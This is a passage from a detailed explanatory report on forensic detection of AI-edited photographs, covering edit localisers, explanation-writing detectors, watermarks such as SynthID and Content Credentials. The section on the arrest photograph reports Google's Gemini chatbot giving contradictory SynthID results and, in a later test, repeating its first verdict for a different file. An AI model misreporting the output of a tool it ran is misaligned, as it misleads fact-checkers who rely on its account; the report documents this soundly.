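The results on the held-out types of edit look less impressive because Nano-Banana made both the altered expressions in the test and all the edits in the training set. A detector that responds to Nano-Banana's trace will flag an altered expression, a moved object or a new font equally well, because all of them carry the same trace. It will also flag a change of weather. Two of the retrained localisers had AUCs of 99.5% and 100% on edits that changed the weather across the whole scene, although they were trained only on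 edits to part of a scene.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried 18 other editors. The detectors trained on Nano-Banana edits had overall AUCs of 45% to 60% on these editors. The only AUC above 73% on a single editor was MVSS-Net's 84.6% on Nano Banana Pro, a later Google model from the same family. At its normal threshold, though, MVSS-Net caught only 18% of that model's edits. The drop from one version to the next suggests that a detector trained for a particular tool can become outdated when the company updates that tool.

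Two attempted remedies had modest effects. In the first, Nguyen and colleagues added 3,000 undone edits, labelled as authentic, and the matching edited images to the vision-language model's training data. This should have taught the model to ignore the trace. Its AUC on Qwen edits rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, but it could still tell undone edits from originals almost as well as before.

In the second, they added 1,355 edits by seven other editors, with their originals, to the training data of a similar model. On edits by five editors absent from its training data, its AUC was 60.2%, compared with 55.6% for a model trained on the same number of extra Nano-Banana edits instead. It also flagged far more authentic photographs as edited, 39% on one part of the test compared with 6% for the model without the extra editors. A much larger and more varied training set might do better, but nobody has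 yet shown that it would work on an editor released afterwards.

### A detector for a known tool

These detectors mostly recognise the editing tool, which can be useful when someone knows which tool to look for. A company could check whether a disputed picture came from its own editor. Investigators who suspect a particular program could train a detector on its output, since with access to the program they can generate as many examples as they need. Nguyen and colleagues used 10,000 image pairs to get near-perfect results, and 450 pairs gave AUCs of 76% for TruFor and 85% for MVSS-Net on Nano-Banana edits.

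Even then, detection can depend on image quality. Halving the image's width and height reduced the retrained TruFor's AUC from 99.1% to 72.6% and PIM's from 98.7% to 82.6%, although MVSS-Net's stayed at 100.0%. Pasting the edited patch into the original also removes most of the trace that the detectors use.

Fact-checkers often don't know which tool produced a political picture, as with the arrest photograph and the altered picture of Trump and Xi. They could run a separate detector for every popular editing tool, but each detector would add its own false alarms. Low scores from all of them could mean either that the photograph is authentic or that it was made with a tool they don't cover.

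A high score suggests that a picture has passed through a certain program, but pictures whose edits were undone would also score high, and they show only what the camera recorded. If the White House had used such an editor only to brighten the arrest photograph, a detector trained on that editor would probably have flagged the result, just as it would flag the version with tears. To tell those two pictures apart, a detector would have to respond to what had changed in the scene.

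## Detectors that try to judge meaning and intent

Several research groups are trying to build detectors that respond to what a picture shows. In their view, pixel traces are weak evidence because they fade when someone resaves a file and differ from one editor to the next. But anyone who changes a photograph's meaning has to change a part that carries it. Tan and colleagues argue that people and vision models both rely on a few such parts to understand a picture, so a localiser should concentrate on them. *The Age of Synthetic Realities* (2023), an overview of fake media, adds that telling malicious changes from harmless ones takes context.

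The idea of judging an image's meaning is older than current AI editors. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the Media Forensics programme from 2016 to 2020. According to *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), the programme separated pixel errors and violations of physics from violations of "semantic integrity", in which a picture conflicts with its context or with other evidence. A later programme, Semantic Forensics, concentrated on meaning. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) gives the example of weather that does not match the time and place of a photograph. To make test material, people added contradictions by hand to genuine pairs of images and captions, according to *Twitter-COMMs* (2021).

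Checks like these need something outside the picture, such as a caption or a weather record. The newer detectors work from the picture alone.

### TRACE and the prominent object

Tan and colleagues published a localiser called TRACE in April 2026. It works in three steps:

1. TRACE passes the photograph through SAM3, a general model for outlining objects. Tan and colleagues kept SAM3's main network fixed and trained only some added layers and the part that draws the outline. The result is a rough map of where the edit may be.
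2. Filters extract fine detail from the red, green and blue channels separately, because an edit may disturb one colour more than the others. TRACE feeds this detail into SAM3, so that the rough map also reflects faint disturbances.
3. Another network derives two sets of features from the rough map, one for the content of the suspicious region and one for its edges. It scans both together along rows and columns, in both directions, and keeps a region only if the evidence is consistent with its surroundings.

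Nothing in TRACE represents what a picture means, although Tan and colleagues call its third step "semantic-constrained reasoning". The training data consist of images and correct maps of the edited pixels and their edges, without captions or descriptions of the change. TRACE therefore learns where edits tend to be and what they look like, but it cannot learn how an edit changes a picture's meaning, as when added tears make a defiant arrest look humiliating.

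Tan and colleagues compared TRACE with seven other localisers on 3,490 test images. Overlap scores for TRACE and four of the rivals were as follows:

| Localiser | All test images | Semantic edits only |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| SAM2-UNet | 0.702 | 0.742 |
| MMFusion | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| EITLNet | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.601 | 0.622 |

Tan and colleagues retrained all the rivals on the same data, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the runner-up, SAM2-UNet, is a general network for outlining objects and has no forensic component. SAM3 with its retrained layers, without the other two steps, scored 0.749, more than any rival. The filters raised this to 0.770, and the final step raised it to 0.789. Most of TRACE's lead therefore comes from a better tool for outlining objects.

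A localiser that always marked the most prominent object would often be right on this test material. Of the 23,632 image pairs in the collection, only 4,899 (21%) contain edits designed to change the meaning of the picture. The other 18,733 are ordinary splices, copies and removals. Tan and colleagues made 17,005 of these from photo collections meant for research on finding the most eye-catching object in a picture, by pasting, moving or removing that object. They took the rest from existing forgery collections and kept only edits that mostly fell on a prominent object.

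Marking the whole main object can't fully explain TRACE's overlap of 0.847. Each semantic edit changes one of three to five regions inside that object. If the regions were equally large, marking the whole object would give an overlap of only 0.20 to 0.33. TRACE must be marking a smaller area.

The detector could still be picking up traces of one editing tool. Tan and colleagues made all the semantic edits with a single model, InstructPix2Pix, and used its output for both training and testing. Six of the seven competing methods also did better on the semantic edits than on the full test set, which would be odd if those edits left weaker pixel traces. Tan and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the smaller variety of images, and they may be right.

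The TRACE paper reports no test on an editor missing from the training data and no false-positive rate on authentic photographs. It does report tests on blurred, noisy and compressed images. TRACE's overlap was still 0.735 after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 0.666 after heavy blurring. Blurring removes fine detail, so this suggests that TRACE depends largely on the shapes of objects.

*Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) offers a way to test this. It describes forgeries that alter only traces, such as the noise or compression in one part of a photograph, and leave the scene unchanged. A localiser that relies on traces should find these forgeries, while one that relies on prominent objects should miss them. A simpler test would be to run TRACE on the authentic photograph in each of its image pairs and count how often it marks something.

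### Naming what changed

PIXAR, a dataset by Shang and colleagues, labels what was edited as well as where. It has about 388,000 pairs of original and edited images for training and 42,000 for testing. Each pair comes with a per-pixel map of the edit and the class of the altered object, such as "cat", which people assigned by hand. The dataset covers eight types of edit: replacing an object with another of the same class, replacing it with one of a different class, removing an object, adding one, changing an object's colour, changing its material, changing its motion, and replacing the background.

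Shang and colleagues used PIXAR to retrain SIDA, the detector built on a vision-language model. The retrained detector gives a verdict, a map of the edited pixels, the class of the altered object and a sentence such as "A banana was added to the image." On the test set, the smaller of two models reached an overlap of 0.18 and named the correct class in 36% of cases, while the larger reached 0.19 and 37%.

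The per-pixel maps contributed less to these gains than the headline comparison suggests. SIDA, trained on the usual masks, had an overlap of 0.12 and named 27% of the classes correctly. A model trained on per-pixel maps, using the same limited part of the training data, reached 0.15 and 28%. The remaining gains came from training on the full collection, which has more types of edit. The test also scores every model against per-pixel maps, which favours the models that learned from them.

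Results depended heavily on the editor. On test edits by Qwen-Image, which had also made the training edits, the smaller model's overlap was 0.26 and it got 52% of the classes right. On edits by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, these figures fell to 0.12 and 26%. Across all editors, the model caught 75% of the edits and wrongly flagged 10% of the authentic photographs.

A correct class gives little information about what an edit means. Adding tears to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face and recolouring her coat could both count as changes to a "person". A model could also name some classes correctly by picking the most prominent object, without detecting any edit.

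### Giving reasons

Nguyen and colleagues tried to train a detector to explain its decisions. To create training examples, a vision-language model compared each original with its Nano-Banana edit, read the editing instruction and wrote several claims about visible evidence, each tied to a region. A second model, which received only the edited image, dropped any claim that it could not confirm. People then reviewed 200 of the resulting explanations and rated 19% fully acceptable, 63% partly acceptable and 18% unacceptable. The explanations usually named the right change, but many cited flaws in texture, lighting or perspective that the picture did not support.

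Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same small vision-language model on the same images to write its answer in different ways. The AUCs on new Nano-Banana edits were as follows:

| What the model wrote | AUC |
|---|---|
| Verdict and boxes around the edit | 93.1% |
| Verdict, boxes, type of edit and intent | 92.7% |
| Reasons first, then the full answer | 53.1% |
| Full answer first, then reasons | 65.3% |
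| Full answer first, then reasons, with more training weight on the answer | 87.2% |

The model performed barely better than chance when it wrote its reasons before its verdict, although the images still contained usable evidence. Among the images that the reasoning model classified as authentic, the model that gave only a verdict and boxes still separated edits from originals with an AUC of 92.7%.

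The errors came from how the model began its explanations, which largely determined the verdict before it had written down any evidence. When the first claim pointed to a region, the verdict was "edited" 96.5% of the time. The model began that way for only a fifth of the edited images, so it called most of the others authentic.

Two further experiments examined whether the reasons affected the verdict:

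- Nguyen and colleagues gave the model the reasons it had written for a different image. Its verdict followed those reasons every time, whatever the picture in front of it showed.
- They erased the region that the model had cited and filled the gap from its surroundings. This changed the verdict from "edited" to "authentic" for 77% of the edits, compared with 37% when they erased a random region of the same shape. The same thing happened with authentic photographs that the model had wrongly flagged (68% against 37%).

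So the reasons did determine the verdict, but that doesn't help when the reasons are wrong. Resaving the file also reversed 17% of the correct "edited" verdicts, even though it changed the pixels by an average of only 0.05 grey levels out of 255.

Putting the verdict first helped partly because it no longer depended on the reasons. But the verdict was only about one word in a response of nearly 300, so it had little influence on what the model learned. Giving the verdict half of the training weight raised the AUC to 87.2%. Even then, at its normal threshold, the model caught only 28% of the edits and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the authentic photographs. Its AUC on Qwen-Image-Edit's edits was 64.3%.

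The model's explanations always agreed with its verdicts, but it wrote them afterwards, so they can't show how it reached those verdicts. The trace test suggests that the models that answer without giving reasons respond partly to the trace left by Nano-Banana. A fact-checker could therefore receive a correct verdict based on that trace, followed by a fluent but irrelevant explanation about shadows.

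Larger systems showed the same gap between verdicts and reasons in a 2026 contest. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five finalists on 200,000 images. They scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for telling real images from fake ones, where 1 is perfect, but between 0.34 and 0.42 for citing the same visual evidence as the reference explanations. The evidence scores may understate how well the finalists did, because a system could point to a real flaw that the reference had missed.

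### Guessing the purpose of an edit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model to classify the likely purpose of an edit as improving the look of a picture, advertising, privacy, misinformation, tampering with a document or text, changing someone's identity, or humour. "Purpose" here means a plausible use of the edit, since nobody can tell the editor's motive from the pixels. Two vision-language models provided the correct labels by comparing each edit with its original. They were not given the editing instructions, because the polite wording had made every edit look benign.

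The model's answers matched these labels 64.2% of the time on the types of edit in its training data. Always answering "improving the look", the most common label, would have been right 58.6% of the time. On the simpler question of whether an edit was harmful, the model was right 76.8% of the time, against 69.9% for always answering "no". It correctly labelled about half of the misinformation and only 5% of the humour, the distinction at issue in the dispute over the White House picture.

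These figures cover only the edits that the model had already flagged, about half of the total. They also have a natural ceiling, because two human reviewers agreed on the main purpose in only 79% of cases.

The model did worse on three types of edit missing from its training data: altered expressions, moved objects and changed fonts. Its agreement with the labels fell to 51.2%, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 79.2%. It recognised 36% of the harmful edits but also called 39% of the harmless ones harmful, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. These results give little reason to use such a model on pictures like the arrest photograph.

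### Both faces could be real

Better training might improve these scores, but a program that judges a picture only by its content has a deeper problem. If Levy Armstrong had wept and a photographer had caught the moment, the genuine photograph could look the same to a viewer as the White House version. The altered picture shows a scene that a camera could have recorded, and it contains no contradiction to find. Such a program would have to give both pictures the same verdict, so it could flag the fake only by also flagging the genuine photograph.

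Content can still provide some evidence of editing. In a made-up example, 10 of 1,000 arrest photographs are edited. Tears appear in half of the edited photographs, because editors add them for drama, and in 5% of the authentic ones. That makes 5 edited photographs with tears and about 50 authentic ones. A photograph with tears therefore has about a 9% chance of being edited, compared with 1% for arrest photographs overall. This might justify a closer look, but if a program flagged every arrest photograph with tears, about 91% of those it flagged would be authentic.

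TRACE's test set favours edits that are hard to detect from their content. Tan and colleagues edited the regions that the captioning model could not work out from the rest of the picture when they were covered. If the rest of the picture does not determine what belongs in a region, comparing the region with its surroundings is unlikely to reveal false content.

Removed objects can be just as hard to catch. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, Nano-Banana removed a speedboat and its wake from a lake. The claims written for that edit could describe only the even surface of the water and a band along the top of the picture. The model that gave a verdict and boxes caught 39% of removed objects, compared with 70% of added ones.

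The objection applies only to judgements of content, and only when the new content is possible. It fails in several situations.

The picture may contain a physical error. No camera could have recorded the fused fingers in the picture of Trump bowing to Xi, so a program could in principle reject it without knowing anything about the meeting. The same goes for a shadow that falls the wrong way. However, checking for such errors catches only careless edits.

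A program may also be able to compare several photographs of the same event. A face could plausibly be calm or weeping, but not both at the same instant. The two versions of the Trump and Xi picture put different women in the same place. A program given both could find the contradiction even though neither woman looks out of place.

Known facts can rule out a scene that looks normal, such as snow in a photograph supposedly taken in Rome in July. Semantic Forensics was aimed at this kind of check, which requires information about who is in the picture and where and when it was taken. An anonymous picture of a private person often comes without any of that information.

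Documents are the most promising case, because one part of a text often constrains another. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that first searches a document for visual signs of forgery. A vision-language model then uses the surrounding words to find clean word swaps, which leave no visual trace. For example, a forged total on an invoice may no longer equal the sum of the items.

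Text in a photograph rarely allows such a check. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, Nano-Banana changed the warning on a trail sign from bear activity to fire danger, an edit labeled with the highest level of potential harm. Both warnings make sense on a trail, and nothing else on the sign would show which one was in the original photograph.

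## Invisible watermarks on edited photographs

An invisible watermark is a signal that an AI tool hides in the pixels of every image it makes or edits, so that a matching detector can look for it later. The detector doesn't interpret the scene, so it can check a calm face as easily as a weeping one. The best-documented system is Google's SynthID, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) described how it works.

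### How SynthID adds and reads a mark

SynthID marks an image after the AI model has finished it, so the same system works with any image model. It consists of two neural networks. An encoder changes the finished image very slightly, and a decoder gives any image a score for how likely it is to carry the mark. Gowal and colleagues trained the two together, roughly as follows:

1. The encoder marks some images, and others stay unmarked.
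2. Software alters both groups at random, for example by cropping or compressing them.
3. The decoder scores every image, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its mistakes.
4. A limit on how different a marked image may look from its unmarked version keeps the encoder from making the signal visible.

Deciding whether an image is marked requires a threshold for the decoder's score. Developers set it by running the decoder on images they know are unmarked and picking a score that only a fixed share of them exceed. With 10,000 unmarked images and a target of 0.1%, ten would score above the threshold. Developers can set a second threshold in the same way using marked images, and the system can report an inconclusive result when a score doesn't clearly fit either group.

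The encoder can also hide a short message in the image, such as a code for the model or customer that produced it. The version Gowal and colleagues tested holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image.

That version, SynthID-O, is for partner companies, and Google uses a different one on its own images. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and altered them in 30 ordinary ways, including colour changes, noise, overlaid text, compression and combinations of these. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found the mark in 99.98% of the altered images. With every alteration at its harshest setting, it found the mark in 99.72% of images, and in 98.06% for the harshest combinations. The best of seven rivals found 90.6% at random settings and 83.4% at the harshest.

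These figures suggest that the mark will survive the cropping and compression a picture goes through when people share it. But the 30 alterations did not include AI editing, so the test doesn't show what happens when another company's model redraws a marked image.

### The same mark for an exposure fix and a forged tear

A Google image editor would add the same watermark to the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest whether someone had asked it to brighten the picture or to add tears. The watermark is good evidence that a Google tool processed the file, but it doesn't show which part of the picture changed or whether its meaning did. The same is true of the trace the editor leaves, which may partly be the watermark itself, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

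In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 10 contain a deceptive edit, 4 of them made with a tool that adds watermarks. People have used the same tool to brighten or sharpen another 50, and the remaining 940 carry no watermark. A nearly perfect decoder would flag the 4 watermarked deceptions, the 50 harmless edits and, by mistake, about one photograph without a watermark. Only about 7% of the flagged photographs would be deceptive, and the decoder would miss the other 6 deceptive ones.

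The result is harder to interpret when only part of a picture carries the mark, as when someone pastes a marked face into an unmarked original. Most watermark detectors give one verdict for the whole image, and Sander, Fernandez and colleagues point out in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) that the signal fades as the marked area shrinks. Gowal and colleagues list partly marked images among the problems they still have to work on.

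Sander and colleagues built a decoder that decides separately for each pixel whether it is watermarked. They tested it on images with five different messages, each hidden in a tenth of the picture. Even after they flipped the images and changed the contrast, the decoder found areas that overlapped with the true ones by more than 85% and read more than 95% of the hidden bits correctly.

In principle, this could show a fact-checker which face came from an AI tool. But the tool would have to mark only the new face, because if it marked its entire output, the map would cover the whole picture. The test areas were also fairly large. The decoder works on images of about 256 by 256 pixels, and at that size a face that fills 1% of a 4000 by 3000 photograph would measure only about 19 by 34 pixels.

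Sander and colleagues leave the user to decide how much of a picture must be marked for it to count as "AI-edited". A low threshold would flag a picture whose artist had used AI to fill in a corner of the background. A threshold of 5% would not flag that picture, but it would also miss a photograph in which a new face covers 1% of the area.

A watermark could instead carry a description of the edit. *AngelFingerprint* (Kung, Waseda et al., 2026) modifies an image model so that its edits contain a hidden version of the user's instruction, encoded as 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A second network recovers those numbers from the picture. Out of 200 possible instructions, the closest match to the recovered numbers was correct 86% of the time, and the correct instruction was among the five closest 99% of the time. Programs that guessed the instruction from the visible content of the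 same pictures were right about 20% of the time.

This mark could distinguish "brighten the photo" from "make her cry", which SynthID cannot do. However, the 200 candidates in Kung and colleagues' matching test always included the correct instruction, and a fact-checker would have no such list. Writing out an unknown instruction is harder than matching one to a list, though the recovered numbers might still show that the edit involved a face or an emotion. A company would also have to be willing to store a trace of its customers' instructions in every picture they made.

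### Marking the original before anyone edits it

A photographer or news agency can also watermark the original. If the mark survives editing, they could look for it in altered copies to trace where those came from. If it instead breaks wherever the image is edited, they could use the damage to find out what changed.

In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested eleven kinds of watermark against seven AI models and methods that regenerate images, edit them or turn them into video. Most of the watermarks became undetectable. Two older ones, StegaStamp and MBRS, remained detectable in some cases, but they reduced image quality.

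To investigate why, Lu and colleagues added artificial patterns to 1,000 photographs, ranging from broad and smooth to fine and detailed, and compared the patterns before and after editing. The broad ones mostly survived, while the medium and fine ones largely disappeared. They suggest that image models learn to get the overall content right and smooth over unnecessary detail. Blurring has a similar effect and takes much less computation to simulate, so they trained their own watermark, VINE, on blurred images. It survived editing better than the earlier watermarks.

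VINE did less well against FLUX.1 Kontext, a newer editor that follows written instructions. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested VINE and two other watermarks against this editor. The table shows how often each watermark was still detectable after the edit, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Bedrooms | Churches | General scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
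| VINE | 24% | 42% | 65% |
| TrustMark | 16% | 42% | 61% |
| SleeperMark | 18% | 34% | 75% |

The instructions for bedrooms and churches changed the type of scene, for example by turning a church into a gothic cathedral. The instructions for general scenes included changing the lighting and adding small objects such as a butterfly, which are closer to subtle semantic edits. The editor still destroyed between a quarter and two-fifths of the watermarks in general scenes.

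Wu and colleagues tried retraining the decoders on up to 3,200 edited images, but this barely helped, probably because the edit had erased the information. Retraining the editor to preserve marks worked much better, raising detection to between 97.8% and 100%. They also checked that the retrained editor wasn't adding the same mark to every image. It left at least about 99% of unmarked images unmarked, and it preserved messages that were not in its training data. This approach only works if the company behind the editor takes part.

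Some other watermarks survive editing better. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight that are embedded in the random noise from which an AI model generates a picture. After a single edit by any of five editors, seven of the eight were still detectable at least 98.6% of the time. The exception, Tree-Ring, was detectable 63% to 80% of the time, and about 6% of the time after five edits in a row. Blurring, compression and similar damage after the edit lowered the scores of three more. Most of these methods mark an image while the model generates it, though, so they are less suited to camera photographs, the starting point for subtle semantic edits.

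A watermark that survives editing can also mislead. If a news agency had marked the arrest photograph and the mark was still readable after someone added the tears, a checker would correctly trace the edited picture to the agency, and a viewer could easily conclude from this that the agency had photographed her crying.

### Finding the edit from a damaged mark

EditGuard, a system from 2024, addresses this with two marks. A robust mark identifies the owner, and a fragile one breaks wherever someone changes the picture. The system works on spliced edits, but regenerating the whole image damages the fragile mark everywhere.

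Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ReliaGuard*, measured the difference on 900 edits of 300 images, each saved in both forms. These are the overlap scores of four systems at their normal thresholds:

| System | Spliced edits | Full regenerations |
|---|---|---|
| EditGuard | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| StableGuard | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| OmniGuard | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| ReliaGuard | 0.95 | 0.86 |

EditGuard scored 0.16, the same as a system that marked the whole picture as edited, because the edited regions covered 16% of the image on average. With its threshold raised so that it wrongly marked only 1% of the background, it found almost nothing in either kind of edit.

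*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) reports that EditGuard's pixel F1 was 0.86 on partial edits made in Photoshop and 0.34 on images that an AI model had fully rewritten. PAI, the rival method, did better on the rewritten images (0.80) but worse on the Photoshop edits (0.66).

ReliaGuard, Wang and colleagues' own system, does well on both. It adjusts its mark until it is readable in both the protected photograph and a copy that has passed through an image model's encoder and decoder. The mark therefore survives, somewhat weakened, in parts of the picture that an editor has only redrawn. The detector looks for places where the mark is weaker than in the surrounding area, instead of treating any weakness as an edit.

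Small edits are still harder to locate. When the edit covered 3% of the image, ReliaGuard's overlap was 0.88 on spliced edits and 0.76 on full regenerations, where the next-best system scored 0.28. TruFor, which locates edits without a watermark, averaged about 0.05 on full regenerations across all edit sizes. The 3% edits are three times the size of the face in the example above, and a tear would be much smaller than the face.

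The results also call for caution because Wang and colleagues made the edits with Stable Diffusion 2, whose encoder and decoder they had also used to design the mark. On full regenerations by the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the overlap was still 0.82, but the two models are closely related, and the test doesn't cover editors like Google's Nano-Banana. Cropping a picture to half its area cut the overlap to about 0.49. The mark also changes the photograph much more than OmniGuard's does, which a news agency might not accept. Its signal-to-noise ratio is about 33 decibels, close to EditGuard's 32, compared with 46 to 50 for OmniGuard. A higher ratio means a closer match to the unmarked picture.

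Marks on originals also work only if someone marked the photograph before the edit. In the arrest case, the same government took, altered and published the photograph. If it had used such a system, it could have marked the altered version, and the mark would have been intact.

### Three answers about the arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, the day of the arrest, reporters asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether the White House picture had a SynthID watermark. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three checks that gave three different results.

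For the first, the reporters uploaded the file from the White House's post, a cropped and resaved copy of it, and the calm version that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted. Gemini replied that, based on SynthID's results, all or part of the first two files were "likely generated or modified with Google AI". It said Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept then reported that the White House had used Google's AI.

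A few hours later, a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company could not reproduce the result and asked whether they could. The reporters again asked Gemini to use SynthID. This time its answer did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It also described the woman as looking stoic, which fits Noem's picture but not the White House one.

They ran the third check less than an hour later. Gemini now replied that, according to SynthID, the image was "not made with Google AI", but that the tool couldn't rule out the use of other companies' products.

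These checks involved SynthID's decoder, which scores an image, and Gemini, a language model that is supposed to run the decoder and report its result in a sentence. A wrong answer could come from the decoder, from Gemini failing to run it, or from Gemini attaching a result to the wrong file. Nothing in the second answer shows that the decoder ran, and the mistaken description suggests that Gemini had mixed up the two pictures.

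The first and third answers both cite SynthID, but they can't both be right. If the decoder's accuracy is close to the published figures, which are for a different version of SynthID, it should rarely miss a watermark or detect one that isn't there. It should also normally give the same file the same score twice. It is therefore more likely that Gemini made an error in running or reporting the check than that the decoder gave two contradictory readings.

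The picture may carry a Google mark that the third check missed or misreported, or it may never have had one. Google had the files and could have searched its logs, but its spokesperson, Katelin Jabbari, ended the exchange with "Sorry, don't have anything for you." The Intercept had not saved the exact wording of its first question, so nobody outside Google could repeat the check precisely.

Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a Gemini error it could reproduce. In *Warning*, Schenk describes making a picture of a confused robot with Gemini, photographing a confused human colleague, and then making a short video of each. In each of four chats, he uploaded a real or an AI-made file, asked about SynthID, then uploaded its counterpart and asked again.

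In all four chats, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. It reported no mark in its own robot picture when the real photograph came first, and a mark in the real photograph when the robot picture came first. Each time, the screen briefly showed Gemini contacting a detection tool, so the decoder may well have given the right result and Gemini misreported it. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk's later tests seemed to confirm this.

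The July error doesn't explain what happened in January. If Gemini had repeated its first result in The Intercept's first check, all the files would have received the same answer, but it distinguished the White House picture from Noem's. Schenk's test still shows that a chatbot can report a wrong result even when the detector behind it works, so people checking images need direct access to the detector. Google offers journalists a separate portal, but it still had a waiting list in July.

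### A fake hospital photograph

In July 2026, SynthID helped identify a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell. He had gone into hospital on 14 June and made few public appearances afterwards. A picture of him in a hospital bed, connected to medical tubes, then spread on Reddit and X. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture and concluded that AI had generated it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

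The watermark was so useful here because the picture was entirely fabricated. There was no original to compare it with, and the scene was plausible because McConnell really had been in hospital. If someone had instead used Google's editor to make him look paler in a real hospital photograph, the detector would have given the same result. Snopes would then have had to find out what the editor had changed, and a reader who concluded that the whole scene was fake would have been wrong.

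### Which companies mark their images

By late summer 2026, several large companies were marking the output of their AI tools and offering the public a way to check for their marks. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, compared them:

| Company | Mark | What its checker covers | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Images, video and audio from Google tools | Missed a Google AI image photographed on a screen |
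| OpenAI | SynthID | Still images and audio from OpenAI tools | Misses files made before OpenAI adopted the mark |
| Meta | Content Seal | Images, video and audio from Meta tools | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| ByteDance | Its own marks | Images and video from TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Signals can be weak in older or altered files |

Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but each company's checker recognises only its own images. eWeek's reporter confirmed this in a small test. Gemini identified a cropped picture from Google's model but missed one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's checker identified a ChatGPT picture but missed images from Gemini and a screenshot of the ChatGPT picture. A fact-checker with a photograph of unknown origin therefore has to try each company's checker, and a result of "no SynthID found" from one of them doesn't rule out SynthID.

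### Why a missing mark proves little

Many deceptive edits probably carry no watermark. The person may have used a tool from a company that doesn't add watermarks, a model that anyone can download and run without one, or ordinary software with no AI. Someone could have made the smiling wrestlers or put the gang's name above Kilmar Abrego Garcia's knuckles by hand in Photoshop. People can also remove or forge watermarks, and Gowal and colleagues accept that no watermark can be perfectly secure.

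Suppose a fact-checker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone edited a photograph, and available watermark checkers cover the tools behind 40% of such edits. If the checkers find nothing, the chance falls only to about 38%, because they would also find nothing on the other 60% of edits. A person who plans a deception can also choose a tool that adds no mark. If such choices reduce coverage to 10%, the chance falls only to about 47%.

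For example, Gemini's third answer about the arrest photograph, even if correct, ruled out only the use of Google's tools, and the White House picture was still doctored.

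## Signed edit records and comparison with the original

A watermark can link a picture to a company's AI tool without showing what the tool changed. Content Credentials, a signed history attached to the picture's file, can in principle show those changes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body, maintains the standard, which Google, OpenAI, TikTok and Sony use.

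### What the record contains

Version 2.3 of the technical specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, calls the signed record a manifest. By July, version 2.4 was current, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). A manifest has these parts:

- Assertions are statements about the image. They can include the camera model, the location, a thumbnail, the editing steps and a hash, which is a long number calculated from the file's data.
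- The claim lists the assertions, so that nobody can swap one without leaving a trace.
- The claim signature seals the claim. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate links that key to a name, such as Sony or Adobe.

The hash ties the manifest to the pixels. Software computes it by running the file's data, except the manifest itself, through a formula that typically returns 256 bits. Changing one pixel changes about half of those bits, so a checker that repeats the calculation will find a mismatch. An article from Poynter, an American journalism institute, calls this "unforgiving" and notes that practical systems need a way to record legitimate edits.

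The manifest records a file's history as a list of actions. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, the list must state whether the file is new or an existing one opened for editing. Later entries can record edits such as cropping, resizing and colour adjustments. When someone opens an existing photograph, the program can store the earlier image as an "ingredient", with a thumbnail and that image's manifest, so that each manifest can lead back to the one before it.

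A code gives the type of source. A camera photograph has the code *digitalCapture*, a fully AI-made picture has *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*, and a photograph with an AI-generated part, such as a new face, has *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*.

### One photograph from camera to feed

Suppose a photographer photographs a mayor listening gravely at a memorial service, and someone later uses an AI editor to make the mayor smile. The table shows the picture at five stages.

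| Stage | What happens to the record | What a reader could see |
|---|---|---|
| A camera that supports the standard takes the picture | The camera signs a manifest with a hash, a thumbnail and the code for a camera photograph | The camera, the time and a small copy of the picture |
| An AI editor that supports the standard adds the smile | The editor signs a new manifest with the code for a partly AI-made picture and keeps the earlier image as an ingredient | That AI changed the photograph, and thumbnails of both faces |
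| Someone crops the result in a program that ignores the standard | The program drops the manifest or leaves one that no longer matches | Nothing, or a warning that the file has changed |
| Someone uploads the signed version to a social network | The network may read the manifest, then usually resizes the picture | A label about AI, the full history or nothing, depending on the network |
| A viewer takes a screenshot | The new file has no manifest | Nothing |

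The AI editor's manifest is the most useful because it contains both faces. If the photograph is 4000 pixels wide and the thumbnail 1000, a face of 300 by 400 pixels shrinks to 75 by 100, still large enough to show a smile. A tear track 12 pixels wide would shrink to 3, and a reader might miss it.

The list of actions is less useful without the pictures. If the same AI editor had only brightened the photograph, its manifest could carry the same code. The specification allows but doesn't require a program to mark the region it changed. Its glossary defines an "editorial transformation" as one that alters the intent or meaning of the content, which is close to the definition of a semantic edit. But the program has to classify its own edit, and it can't judge whether a smile changes the meaning of a photograph of a memorial service.

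### What a valid signature proves

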